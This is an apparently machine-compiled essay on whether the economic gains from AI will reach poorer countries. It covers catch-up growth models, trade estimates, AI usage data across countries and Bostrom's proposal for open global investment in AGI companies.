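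Sub-Saharan Africa has no such cushion. In the baseline, it has 3.0% of world income and 3.1% of world GDP in 2050, which suggests that its residents own about as much abroad as foreigners own in the region. A higher world return would then bring the region little net income from abroad, and a country with foreign debts would have to pay more interest when it refinanced them.

Workers and savers within each country would also fare differently. In the model, workers in a region that keeps the old technology receive a fixed share of its output, about 72% in sub-Saharan Africa, so when capital leaves and output falls, total wages fall by the same proportion. A Nigerian with a pension invested in American shares could gain while her neighbour who lives on wages became poorer.

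### How a ten-year delay becomes a fivefold gap

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, gets to a similar worry with a much simpler model. He makes grants for economic growth at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and wrote the model as the technical note to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). He treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as welding a joint or filing taxes, all of which have to get done. Machines do a fraction f of them and people do the rest:

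Y = (K/f)^f × (AL/(1 − f))^(1−f)

Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and A is their productivity. If machines do 40% of the tasks, the economy spreads its machines evenly over that 40% and its workers over the other 60%. As long as people are needed for some tasks, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains. When f reaches 1, that limit disappears. Output is then proportional to the number of machines, and the economy grows at this rate:

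Growth = share of output invested × yearly output per unit of capital − wear

In his central scenario, f follows an S-shaped curve to 1 over 15 years, and growth in the leading economies rises from 2% to 18% a year. He takes the 18% from a numerical scenario by Korinek and Suh (2024), in which each year a dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output, a tenth of the capital wears out, and people invest 56% of output. The 18% depends as much on people's willingness to save as on what robots can do, because investing only 25% of output would give growth of 2.5% with the same machines.

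Poorer countries go through the same transition D years later. Machines take over a task once they do it more cheaply than people, and the cost of machines falls by half every few years. A country where machines are dearer relative to labour has to wait for more halvings:

D = halving time × log2(cost disadvantage)

If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in Malawi than in the United States, their costs have to halve another 3.3 times before automation pays in Malawi. If costs halve every three years, the lag is about ten years.

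Coefficient Giving illustrates the disadvantage with a robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It would save an employer $15,000 a year in Seattle, where the worker it replaces earns $65,000, but lose an employer $48,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker earns $2,000. Wages alone overstate the difference, because a Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth of an American's salary but also process fewer accounts. Expensive loans, unreliable electricity and a shortage of engineers also raise the cost of automation in Malawi. Its economy relies more on farming and other physical work, which AI will probably automate later than office work, though the formula leaves this out.

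Latham-Proença can't measure the cost disadvantage directly, so he checks the lag against historical data from Comin and Mestieri (2018), who traced 25 technologies across 139 countries. The internet and personal computers reached slow-adopting countries about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. Countries outside the West then used new technologies about half as intensively, so he adds a few years and settles on ten. A ten-year lag is compatible with open models being months behind closed ones, since a lag in productive use includes the time it takes to buy equipment and reorganise firms.

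The central result is that average income in low- and middle-income countries other than China, home to 5.4 billion people, is 4.95 times as high after 25 years if the AI boost reaches them at once than if it comes ten years late. Starting from today's $4,200, the model gives about $108,000 a head with immediate adoption and $22,000 with the delay. The "loss" is therefore a delayed gain, since incomes still rise to about five times today's level on the delayed path.

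Once both paths are growing at the new rate, the ratio between them is e^(B × D), where B is the extra annual growth from AI and D is the lag in years. With 16 percentage points of extra growth and a ten-year lag, the ratio is e^1.6, or about 4.95. The table shows the ratio for other assumptions, with normal growth at 2%.

| Growth after the transition | 5-year lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
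| 3.5% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 7.7% (half of remaining tasks automated) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 12.1% (three-quarters automated) | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 18% (all automated) | 2.2 | 5.0 | 24.5 |

The top two rows are close to what forecasters expect. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), economists in a large survey predicted US growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 even if AI advanced extremely fast by 2030. AI experts in the same exercise predicted about 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that some of the economists doubted a developed country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. On these forecasts, a ten-year delay costs a poor country a seventh to a quarter of its potential income, a serious loss but far smaller than four-fifths.

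Latham-Proença answers that the forecasters expect regulation and other obstacles to prevent full automation, whereas he asks what would follow if it happened. He adds that over the past five years, people who expected a lot from AI have been right more often than those who didn't. Growth could exceed 18% if AI also automates research.

He acknowledges a tension between very fast growth and a long lag. If the cost of machines halved every year instead of every three, a tenfold disadvantage would take 3.3 years to overcome, and the income ratio would be 1.7 instead of 4.95. The worst outcome for poor countries requires either machines that transform rich economies quickly but get cheaper slowly, or obstacles that cheap machines don't remove, such as a failing power grid.

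The model also leaves out trade, capital flows and who owns the machines. In a fully automated economy, nearly all income goes to the owners of capital and land, so if foreign investors paid for Malawi's robots, early adoption would raise its GDP far more than its residents' income. A ministry that wanted faster adoption would also have to consider how to finance the machines.

### What happens after the gap opens

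The calculation stops after 25 years, when the gap stops growing. Coefficient Giving sets out four ways the story could continue:

- Growth stays high everywhere, and incomes remain about five times lower than they would have been with immediate adoption.
- The boost fades in the leading countries. Poorer ones still have theirs to come, so they grow faster for a while and the gap closes.
- Growth keeps accelerating and the gap explodes. Those ahead might use their lead to fix the rules permanently, or goods might become so abundant that income stops mattering.
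- Poorer countries outgrow the leaders and catch up while growth is still high.

Latham-Proença thinks only the last of these would justify treating the gap as a passing problem. He doesn't expect it by default, because it requires growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy, while the transition he describes depends on machines that someone has to buy. But he concedes more than he needs to, because his estimate of the damage, $1.25 quadrillion in today's money, counts only income missed during the 25 years. Catching up later wouldn't give that income back to people who had been poor in the meantime.

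Latham-Proença is less sure about the lag. AI might shorten it by replacing scarce experts, for instance if a Nigerian chemical plant could run without the engineers it can't hire. Strict regulation in rich countries might also slow the leaders. He takes both points seriously but doubts they outweigh low wages, costly capital and poor infrastructure.

### Losing the advantage of cheap labour

Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the essay, thought it was too hopeful in describing a fixed delay in adoption. Many countries have never fully adopted electricity, let alone computers. The few that did catch up with the rich world used low wages to win export business, then reinvested the earnings in machinery. If AI automates the low-wage work, later countries may have no way to start this process. Latham-Proença agrees that poor countries could automate less as well as later, and says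 this would strengthen his case for helping them.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warn that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made from joining the world economy over the past half-century. Those countries mostly sell labour-intensive goods and raw materials, and new technology may reduce the need for both. New technology also tends to produce a few dominant firms, usually in rich countries, which can charge the rest of the world high prices. Korinek and Stiglitz recommend policies to soften these effects within developing countries and reforms to international economic rules to spread the gains more widely.

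The harm they describe doesn't depend on a poor country adopting late. Suppose sewing a shirt costs $4 in Italy and $1 in Ethiopia, and a robot can then do it for 80 cents in either place. The Ethiopian factory would have to cut its price to 80 cents or lose its customers. Buying the same robot would keep it in business but remove its cost advantage, so a buyer in Milan might prefer a factory nearby. Ethiopia would lose wages in either case. Latham-Proença's equations don't include this loss, because poor countries in his model keep growing at their normal 2.5% a year until the AI boost arrives.

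The shirt example depends on a robot that can handle cloth cheaply. Latham-Proença's result has a similar weakness, because his central scenario assumes that machines can do almost all physical work, from cooking to construction, within the 15-year transition. He concedes that his main point becomes much less important if they can't. Growth in the leading countries would then level off once AI had taken over the office work. Poor countries, with their many young workers, could specialise in the physical goods that machines still couldn't make and sell them to customers whom AI had made richer.

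## The view that trade and cheaper goods will spread the gains

The growth models behind the pessimistic view include almost no trade, so they leave out the gains from importing what AI has made cheaper. A more hopeful view starts from those gains and holds that, if prices fall far enough, most of the value of AI will go to its users, who live all over the world.

### What inventors usually keep

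Earlier inventions mostly benefited their users. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimates that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total gains from innovation in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Consumers got most of the rest through lower prices. By his estimates, a company that finds a cheaper way to make something keeps about 7% of the saving in the first year, and imitators then reduce that share by about a fifth each year. Bayoumi and Haacker (2002), in *It's not what you make, it's how you use IT*, find that the benefits of information technology likewise went mainly to the countries that used it, because the producers' prices kept falling.

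Nordhaus's 2.2% counts only profits above the ordinary return investors expect. AI needs so much equipment that this ordinary return could be very large. Five US firms are expected to invest roughly $775 billion in 2026. At a 10% return, that investment would have to earn about $78 billion a year, partly from foreign customers, before any further earnings counted as an innovator's profit. The 2.2% is also an average over the whole economy, and drug companies appear to keep a much larger share while their patents last.

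The early evidence on AI itself comes from surveys that ask Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up all AI chatbots for a month. The answers measure *consumer surplus*, the value people get beyond the price they pay. Avinash Collis, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, multiplied an average of $98 a month by 82 million users to get a surplus of $97 billion for 2024. AI companies' US revenue that year was about $7 billion, so users got about 93% of the combined total. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates the annual surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier.

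A minority of users account for most of this value. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) found in March 2026 that users wanted an average of $124.50 a month to give up generative AI, but half would have accepted $11.40 or less.

The 93% figure is probably out of date too, since Anthropic's worldwide revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than twice what all AI companies earned in the United States in 2024. Anthropic also ran an operating loss, so investors were covering part of the cost of what its customers use, and prices may have to rise when those investors want their money back.

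### One seller or several

Suppose an insurer in Peru pays clerks $10 to process a claim, and an AI model could do the same work with $1 of computing. The price of the AI determines who gets the $9 saving.

| Who sells the AI | Price per claim | Seller's profit | Insurer's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, no substitute | $9.50 | $8.50 | $0.50 |
| One leading company, with a weaker free model available | $2.90 | $1.90 | $7.10 |
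| Several companies with equally good models | $1.10 | $0.10 | $8.90 |

In the middle row, the insurer could download an open-weight model, run it for $1 and spend another $2 correcting its mistakes. The leading company therefore can't charge more than $3, and this ceiling falls as the open-weight model improves. The insurer's customers benefit only if insurers compete as well. Otherwise the saving stays with the insurer's owners, who may also be foreign.

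The current market looks most like the middle row. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, and research cited in *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) found that the cost of AI models of a given quality fell by about 80% in two years. Users can also switch quickly. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Chinese share of visits to major chatbot sites rose by 10 percentage points in two months, to 13%, according to RAND research cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*. The share then fell back to about 6%, so most users evidently still preferred American models, but the threat of losing customers may be enough to keep prices down.

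This could change. The World Bank notes that the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020, and without good free models the market would move towards the top row. Companies further up the supply chain also face much less competition. The $1 of computing in the example already includes profits for Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Competition between model companies can't remove those profits, and may increase them if the companies bid against each other for scarce chips.

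### From faster tasks to higher incomes

Filippucci and colleagues, four economists at the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and one at Harvard, trace how gains like the insurer's would spread through world trade. They first estimate how much more productive each industry in each country will become over ten years:

Productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × rise in AI adoption

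They set the gain per task at 30%, based on experiments with workers who used AI. A task counts as exposed if AI lets people do it at least 50% faster. Adoption is the share of firms that use AI regularly in their core business, and it follows an S-shaped curve, as it did for earlier technologies. In an industry where 60% of tasks are exposed, a 40-point rise in adoption would increase productivity by 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 7.2%, over the decade. A 5-point rise would add only 0.9%.

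These gains go into a model of the world economy with 76 countries and 45 industries, based on trade in 2019. Industries that become more productive charge less, and their customers pass on some of the saving. Higher productivity in Chinese steelmaking can therefore make a Turkish car cheaper for a German family. Customers also switch away from suppliers that have fallen behind, more readily for oil or metals than for specialised services. Workers can change industries within a country, but total employment stays the same.

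Foreign AI affects a country through three channels. It makes imports cheaper, it changes how well the country's exports compete, and it may teach local firms to use AI when they buy from suppliers that already do. The main scenarios include the first two channels:

| Scenario | Adoption spreads like | AI abilities | Extra annual income growth per head in OECD countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity | Language models of 2023 | 0.03–0.4 points |
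| Central | Computers and the internet | The same models with added software | 0.1–0.95 points |
| Rapid | Mobile phones | The same models with added software | 0.2–1.2 points |

In the central scenario, AI would make people about 10% richer after ten years in the countries that gain most, and about 1% richer in those that gain least. The United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are near the top, helped by large finance and technology industries, while Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom. Among the large economies outside the OECD, Indonesia and South Africa gain least.

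India and China appear to do about as well as the United States, but only if their firms are assumed to use AI 50% more than American firms do, as some surveys suggest. The study's own statistical method produced very low estimates of adoption in both countries.

Differences in adoption explain more of the gap than differences in industry. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, even the countries that benefit least would gain about 0.7 percentage points of productivity growth a year instead of 0.1. But at expected adoption rates, richer countries gain more, so AI widens income gaps even in this fairly hopeful model.

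### Relying on other countries' AI

Filippucci and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one country at a time fails to adopt AI while all the others adopt it. Without adopting AI, the median OECD country gains only about 0.03 percentage points of income growth a year, or 0.3% over the decade. This suggests that cheap imports are not enough to spread the gains.

The gain is small because AI abroad lowers the prices of a country's exports as well as its imports. Suppose a country with an income of 100 imports 30 and exports 30. If its imports become 2% cheaper, its residents save 0.6. If competition also forces its exporters to cut their prices by 1.8%, the exporters lose 0.54, which leaves the country with a net gain of 0.06.

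Countries that sell what AI makes cheaper have the most to lose from staying out. Britain, which sells financial services, and Israel, which sells software, would each lose about 0.2 points a year through weaker competitiveness, roughly a quarter of their total gain in the central scenario. Norway, Australia and Saudi Arabia are vulnerable because buyers of oil and ore switch suppliers over small differences in price. Ireland's exporters would suffer badly, but the country would still gain 0.14 points overall because it imports so many services that benefit from AI.

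This is an extreme case, since no government could keep every firm from using a chatbot, but it shows that cheap imports are a poor substitute for using AI domestically. In the central scenario, imports account for half or more of the gains in some Latin American countries, largely because those countries gain so little from their own use of AI.

Learning from suppliers could help such countries catch up. Filippucci and colleagues estimate this by raising a country's AI adoption according to how much its industries buy from countries that use AI more. The effect makes little difference when they base its strength on evidence of how patented ideas spread. When they make it about six times stronger, Mexico's gains roughly triple, those of Chile, Costa Rica and Colombia rise by 40–90%, and those of Greece and several central and eastern European countries by 30–40%.

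The stronger version is more an illustration than a forecast. The authors chose its strength so that adoption in Latin America would rise as much as in the slowest EU countries, which assumes much of the catch-up. Even so, the ranking of countries barely changed. Tripling Mexico's gain of around 0.1 points would still leave it with about a third of what the leading countries get.

### Adopt and adapt, then advance

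If most of the gains come from using AI, poorer countries should concentrate on using it well. The World Bank advises them to "adopt and adapt, then advance". They would start with existing AI tools, adjust them to local conditions, and develop their own frontier technology only later, if they have the money and skills.

Adopting an existing AI tool can be cheap. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor that runs over text messages gave students nearly a year's worth of extra learning in eight months, at about $5 per student. But imported tools often suit local conditions poorly. One medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria. The World Bank therefore expects the largest benefits to come from adapting tools, for instance by connecting an existing model to local documents or training an open one on local languages, as developers in Southeast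 Asia have done with SEA-LION.

A country can build on experience in less advanced parts of the chip industry to move into more advanced ones. Malaysia spent decades assembling and making chips before a local company launched the country's first home-designed 7-nanometre chip in 2025.

The weak point in this strategy is that AI depends on things many people lack, such as electricity and literacy. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no regular electricity, and nearly nine in ten of the region's 10-year-olds can't read a simple text. The people who least need good advice may also benefit most from it. When small business owners in Kenya got an AI assistant on WhatsApp, only those whose businesses were already doing well benefited.

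The World Bank's figures are less encouraging than its advice. In the most optimistic scenario it cites, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, but only from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Developing countries would still catch up, but more slowly, because their growth advantage would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3.

The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that the countries leading in frontier models "will not necessarily become the largest economic beneficiaries", because how widely a country uses AI depends little on whether it develops AI. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore, for example, use AI more widely than the United States, which the think tank attributes partly to their spending on fast internet and digital training. It also expects gains for countries that control a bottleneck in the supply chain,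 such as Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan, which makes about 90% of certain chemicals needed for chips. It says Europe could benefit as a "smart second mover" in robotics and healthcare, and India could build on its national systems for digital identity and payments if it overcomes its shortage of data centres and reliable power.

These examples show that a country can do well without a frontier AI company, but not that poor countries will. Singapore and the Emirates are rich, and few countries control a bottleneck. The think tank still calls the United States and China "clear winners". Switzerland and Luxembourg rank high in *AI Meets Trade*, which seems to support the think tank's case, but that model counts only the gains from using AI, not whatever the United States earns by selling it, so it can't show whether users gain more than developers.

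### What the trade estimates leave out

*AI Meets Trade* treats AI as free to use. Filippucci and colleagues leave out the cost of producing it and assume that competition will keep prices low, which they consider reasonable over ten years unless strong monopolies emerge. The price could matter a good deal. If a Mexican firm used AI to produce 100 more and paid 20 for foreign tokens, Mexico would gain 80, but only 10 if a monopoly charged 90. Including these payments would lower the estimated gains for countries that buy AI and raise them for countries that sell it.

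The model also omits foreign ownership. It treats the income from all capital used in a country as that country's own, so the profits of an American-owned bank in Mexico City count as Mexican income. Its measure of income adjusts for changes in import and export prices, but not for profits that leave the country.

The model also cannot produce very rapid growth. Even if AI could help with every task and adoption rose from zero to the 80% that Filippucci and colleagues treat as its limit, productivity would rise by only 24% (0.3 × 1 × 0.8). They add half as much again for extra investment, which brings the total to 36%. In Latham-Proença's central scenario, the leading economies eventually grow 18% a year, enough to gain 36% in about two years. The two forecasts therefore differ mainly over what AI will be able to do. Filippucci and colleagues base their estimates on the language models of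 2023, before AI agents could carry out long series of tasks on their own, and they leave out robots. Their model also compares a single "before" with a single "after", so an early lead cannot compound.

The assumption that total employment stays the same may matter most for poorer countries. As with the Kenyan bookkeepers, a fee that goes abroad replaces wages that stayed in Peru. At a price of $1.10 per claim, Peru as a whole gains if the clerks can produce anything worth more than $1.10 in the time they used to spend on each claim. At the monopoly price of $9.50, they would have to produce something worth almost as much as before.

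Competition between AI companies therefore makes it much easier for a country to gain from AI that replaces its workers, as long as those workers have other work to do, which they might not with transformative AI. If AI could do nearly every other job as cheaply as it processes claims, the clerks' time might be worth little more than $1.10 in any job, and most of Peru's gain would disappear even with low prices and open trade.

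## What data on AI use show about the gap between countries

Both pessimistic and optimistic forecasts depend on how fast people outside the leading countries put AI to productive use. Most economic models base that speed on older technologies. Companies that sell AI now publish figures on actual use, which consistently show more use per person in richer countries. The figures are less consistent on whether the gap is closing, partly because they measure different gaps.

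### Wider in points, steady as a ratio

Microsoft publishes regular estimates of AI use in about 150 economies. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines a user as anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. The table combines 2025 figures from Microsoft (2026) with second-quarter 2026 figures from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The Global North is broadly the richer countries, and the Global South the poorer ones.

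| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the North and the South as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed because use is growing at about the same proportional rate in both. If AI spreads along an S-shaped curve, the gap in points should keep growing until adoption in the North slows.

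At its recent pace, the South would reach the North's early-2025 level in late 2028, a lag of about three and a half years. That is much shorter than the ten years Latham-Proença assumes for productive use, but Microsoft's definition of use is very loose. His essay for Coefficient Giving mentions a friend in Benin who constantly uses ChatGPT, including for advice on trading cryptocurrency. Microsoft's measure would count both that friend and an engineer who uses AI to run a factory as users.

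The figures are also estimates. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, Microsoft mainly observes visits to 19 AI tools from Windows desktops and tablets, then scales up the results to include phones. The estimates are therefore least certain where most people go online by phone, as in much of Africa. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) adds that Microsoft captures only part of the use on Apple devices and lacks consolidated data for China, Russia and Iran.

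Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues at the IMF (2026) broke down Microsoft's 2025 data by region in *Unlocking the Potential*. They put AI use at 30% in North America, 22% in Europe and Central Asia, 15% in Latin America, 9% in sub-Saharan Africa and 8% in South Asia. Because these figures come from Microsoft's data, they don't independently confirm its findings.

Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, found that 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. The gap across whole populations would be wider, since a smaller share of people in poor countries is online.

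### Use per person and total use

Anthropic compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means the two shares match. In September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. By the middle of 2026, Australia had taken first place with a score above 6 (Tarre, 2026, *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*). Comparing the 2025 and 2026 scores is a poor way to judge the trend, because in between Anthropic changed how it samples conversations (Anthropic, 2026).

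A populous country can score low on this index and still be one of the biggest users. India accounted for 5.8% of Claude use in November 2025, according to Anthropic, more than any country except the United States. Microsoft's averages imply that about two-thirds of the world's AI users live in the Global South, although people in the Global North are nearly twice as likely to use AI.

This helps explain why the US president's Council of Economic Advisers found so much AI use in middle-income countries. Its January 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, ranks the United States first in model development and computing capacity, with China second and the European Union behind on most measures, according to CADE. American private investment in AI far exceeds that of China and the EU combined.

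Microsoft's figures don't support the council's further argument that adoption is advancing fastest in the United States. In the second quarter of 2026, 33.0% of working-age Americans used AI, which put the country 21st. The US share rose 1.7 percentage points from the first quarter, while South Korea's rose 3.5 points to 40.6%.

The gap between countries in benefits from AI may be larger than user counts indicate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that people get better results from Claude the longer they have used it. Countries that start late would then have less experienced users for some time, even after catching up in numbers.

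### What the saved time is worth

*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper by Fan and Nguyen (2026), tries to estimate the economic value of AI use from data on how people use it. It draws on five samples of about a million Claude conversations each, taken between January 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic's software matched each conversation to a work task, such as writing a press release, and Fan and Nguyen grouped the tasks by occupation. The last three samples also record the user's country.

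Their first measure, the *labour cost equivalent*, is what it would cost to pay people for the time AI saves:

Value of time saved = conversations × hours saved per conversation × hourly wage

Modifying existing software, for example, makes up 4.3% of the classified conversations. If people have 800 million conversations with AI a week, about 34 million are of this kind. Claude estimates that the task takes 3.54 hours without AI and 0.30 hours with it, a saving of 3.24 hours. At the average US wage for computer and mathematical work, $50.89 an hour, the time saved across these conversations would be worth $5.64 billion a week, or $293 billion a year.

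The gains across all tasks, valued at each country's own wages, total $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of the combined GDP of the 86 countries with suitable wage data. They equal 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income ones.

The total depends heavily on the figure of 800 million conversations a week, which is an estimate. Fan and Nguyen start from an outside estimate of 18.9 million monthly Claude users. They assume that half of them use it on any given day and have three conversations each, which makes about 200 million a week. They also assume that Claude has a quarter of the market for professional use, which brings the total to 800 million. Other plausible assumptions give values from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion, in a table whose central estimate is $2.9 trillion. Applying the same assumptions to the headline $2.7 trillion would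 give about $1.4 trillion to $5.6 trillion.

The hours saved are also uncertain, because Claude estimated them itself. Fan and Nguyen recalculated the total using the ends of Claude's confidence intervals and got $2.5 trillion to $2.9 trillion. This shows that Claude's estimates are fairly consistent, but not whether Claude routinely exaggerates how much time it saves. The value of an hour can also be doubtful. Helping a student with coursework counts as 2.52 hours of an educator's time, even if the student would otherwise have done the work alone and unpaid.

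The value of time saved rose from $1.2 trillion in August 2025 to $2.7 trillion in February 2026. Most of the increase comes from more conversations, which Fan and Nguyen infer from visits to Claude's website, assuming its market share stayed at a quarter. If Claude was taking users from its rivals, total AI use grew more slowly than they estimate.

All the conversations come from one provider, Anthropic, and each sample covers about a week. China is missing because Anthropic doesn't operate there. The samples also leave out business traffic, in which companies connect Claude directly to their own software. Fan and Nguyen estimate very roughly that Anthropic's business traffic alone would add $1.14 trillion.

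### Use within each country

Fan and Nguyen's second measure, the *AI concentration index*, compares how the saved time is spread across high-paid and low-paid occupations:

Index = (2/μ) × Σ g(R − ½)e

For each occupation, g is its share of all the hours saved, e is its share of employment, and R is its position in the country's wage ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. μ is the sum of g × e over all occupations. If a country has three equally large occupations, and the lowest-paid gets 10% of the saved time, the middle one 20% and the highest-paid 70%, the index is 0.4. It approaches 1 when a tiny, well-paid group gets all the saved time.

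The index is 0.49 in the United States, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania. American professionals are 23% of workers and get 84% of the saved time. In Tanzania, professionals are fewer than 5% of workers and get almost all of it. (The published formula counts employment twice, so it doesn't always give zero when AI use matches employment, as it is meant to. Counting employment once lowers the American figure to about 0.44, a small change compared with the distance from Tanzania.)

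AI use appears to be spreading to more occupations. The index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110, still just under half, over the following three months. These counts don't show how far it fell. Among the 81 countries with their own wage data in all three samples, the index did not change in 20 because all their classified conversations belonged to a single occupational group.

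That last result may partly be due to Anthropic's privacy protections, which withhold a task from a country's data when too few conversations involve it. In a country with few Claude users, only the most common tasks appear in the data, so use can look narrower than it is. Fan and Nguyen also acknowledge that the recent spread could have occurred because Anthropic attracted a wider range of customers, rather than because AI use changed generally.

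More basically, the software classifies the task rather than the person. If the maize farmer in Brazil asked Claude about her diseased plant, the software might match her question to the work of an agricultural scientist. Brazil's index would then rise as if a well-paid professional had benefited. The index is therefore better evidence of the kinds of work people ask AI to do than of who gains from it.

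World Bank researchers found a similar pattern in the same Claude data. In middle-income countries, 48% of use relates to information technology jobs and 24% to teaching, according to eTrade for all. The two fields make up nearly three-quarters of use there, compared with just over half in high-income countries.

Fan and Nguyen also looked for reasons why some countries use AI more widely. The index fell faster where English is an official language, perhaps because AI models learn more about a country's laws and schools when its documents are in English. But the effect is tiny, about 0.004 to 0.006 every three months, compared with a gap of 0.49 between Tanzania and the United States.

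Income is an uncertain explanation for the gap between countries. Anthropic (2026) reported that GDP per head explains differences in adoption well, but *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes this. In Fan and Nguyen's data, richer countries save more time relative to GDP, but the link disappears once the researchers account for other differences, including how well a country's laws and regulators are prepared for AI. Rich countries tend to be better prepared, so the effects of income and preparedness are hard to separate.

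### Effects on national productivity

Time saved on a task raises national output only if people do something useful with it. A survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which Fan and Nguyen cite, shows little sign of such gains yet. Most of the firms surveyed in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia reported no measurable effect of AI on their productivity or employment so far. All four countries are rich, so the survey provides no direct evidence about places where adoption is lower.

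For sub-Saharan Africa, the evidence of benefits comes from individual projects. Schindler and colleagues report that AI advice services for farmers, some delivered by text message, have raised yields and incomes by more than 10%. They project that if current conditions persist, AI will raise productivity across the region by only 0.2% over ten years, partly because about 77% of jobs there involve mostly tasks that today's AI can do little to help with, compared with about 45% in Europe. With much wider adoption, they project a gain of 2.1%.

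A new technology can have large effects in Africa, as the internet did. Schindler and colleagues cite research that found employment rose by 4–10% in areas connected to new undersea cables. Researchers could compare these areas with others the cables had not yet reached. AI chatbots became available in most countries almost at once, so their effect on a national economy is harder to isolate.

### Why use does not show who profits

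If a programmer in Bengaluru who earns $10 an hour saves 3.24 hours by using Claude, Fan and Nguyen's method values the saving at $32.40. As with the Peruvian insurer's claims, whether the employer, its clients or Anthropic gets most of that value depends on prices and competition. The estimate is $32.40 in all three cases because the method doesn't subtract what users pay for AI.

Microsoft's figures have the same limitation, since they count a student with a free account and an employee with an expensive subscription each as one user. Income from selling AI depends on who pays and which company they pay. The World Bank calculates that the United States has produced 62% of all notable AI models and received more than 73% of the world's funding for AI start-ups. India has produced 0.2% of the models. India's 5.8% share of Claude use brings in revenue for Anthropic, but gives Indians no claim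 on the company's profits unless they own shares in it.

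## The case for letting anyone in the world buy a share

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies build advanced AI under rules set by a government, with shares that people and states everywhere could buy. He intends this arrangement for the years before machines far surpass people, and he tentatively prefers it to the alternatives, all of which he considers imperfect.

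### How open global investment would work

Bostrom's most detailed example is a single American company, AGI Corp, listed on a stock exchange. Private investors, pension funds and *sovereign wealth funds* (investment funds owned by states) buy its shares. Rival powers may buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.

All shares earn part of the profits but carry different numbers of votes. In his illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has 10 and a Class C share has 1,000. Anyone in the world could buy Class A. The company might reserve the other two for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, with some of Class C going to the founders. Ideally, charities that exist to benefit all of humanity would own a significant part of the company.

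The US government could still stop AGI Corp from releasing a product it considered unsafe. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company would also make seizure harder by keeping some of its data centres abroad.

Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. A single company could pause to test its systems without losing its lead, while several would compete, which usually speeds up progress and lowers prices.

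He gives three reasons for building on company shares. First, property laws are well established, while a new treaty organisation for AI would be largely untested. Second, wide ownership would give influential people in many countries a reason to defend the company's rights, and give rival states something to gain from the company's success. Third, companies and investors could start at once, which matters if transformative AI is close.

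### A Manhattan Project, a CERN or an Intelsat for AI

Other proposals are named after large government projects. The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. CERN is the European physics laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider. Intelsat, a treaty organisation founded in the 1960s, built a worldwide satellite network.

| Model | Owners | Source of money | Drawbacks, according to Bostrom |
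|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government | Its taxpayers | Excludes the rest of the world and concentrates power in a security agency |
| CERN | Several governments | Their taxpayers | Slow to set up, and secrets are hard to keep with staff from many countries |
| Intelsat | Member countries, largely in proportion to what they invest | Mostly governments | Needs a treaty, and many governments would struggle to pay |
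| Open global investment | Anyone who buys shares | Mostly private investors | Poor people have little influence, and the host country taxes the profits |

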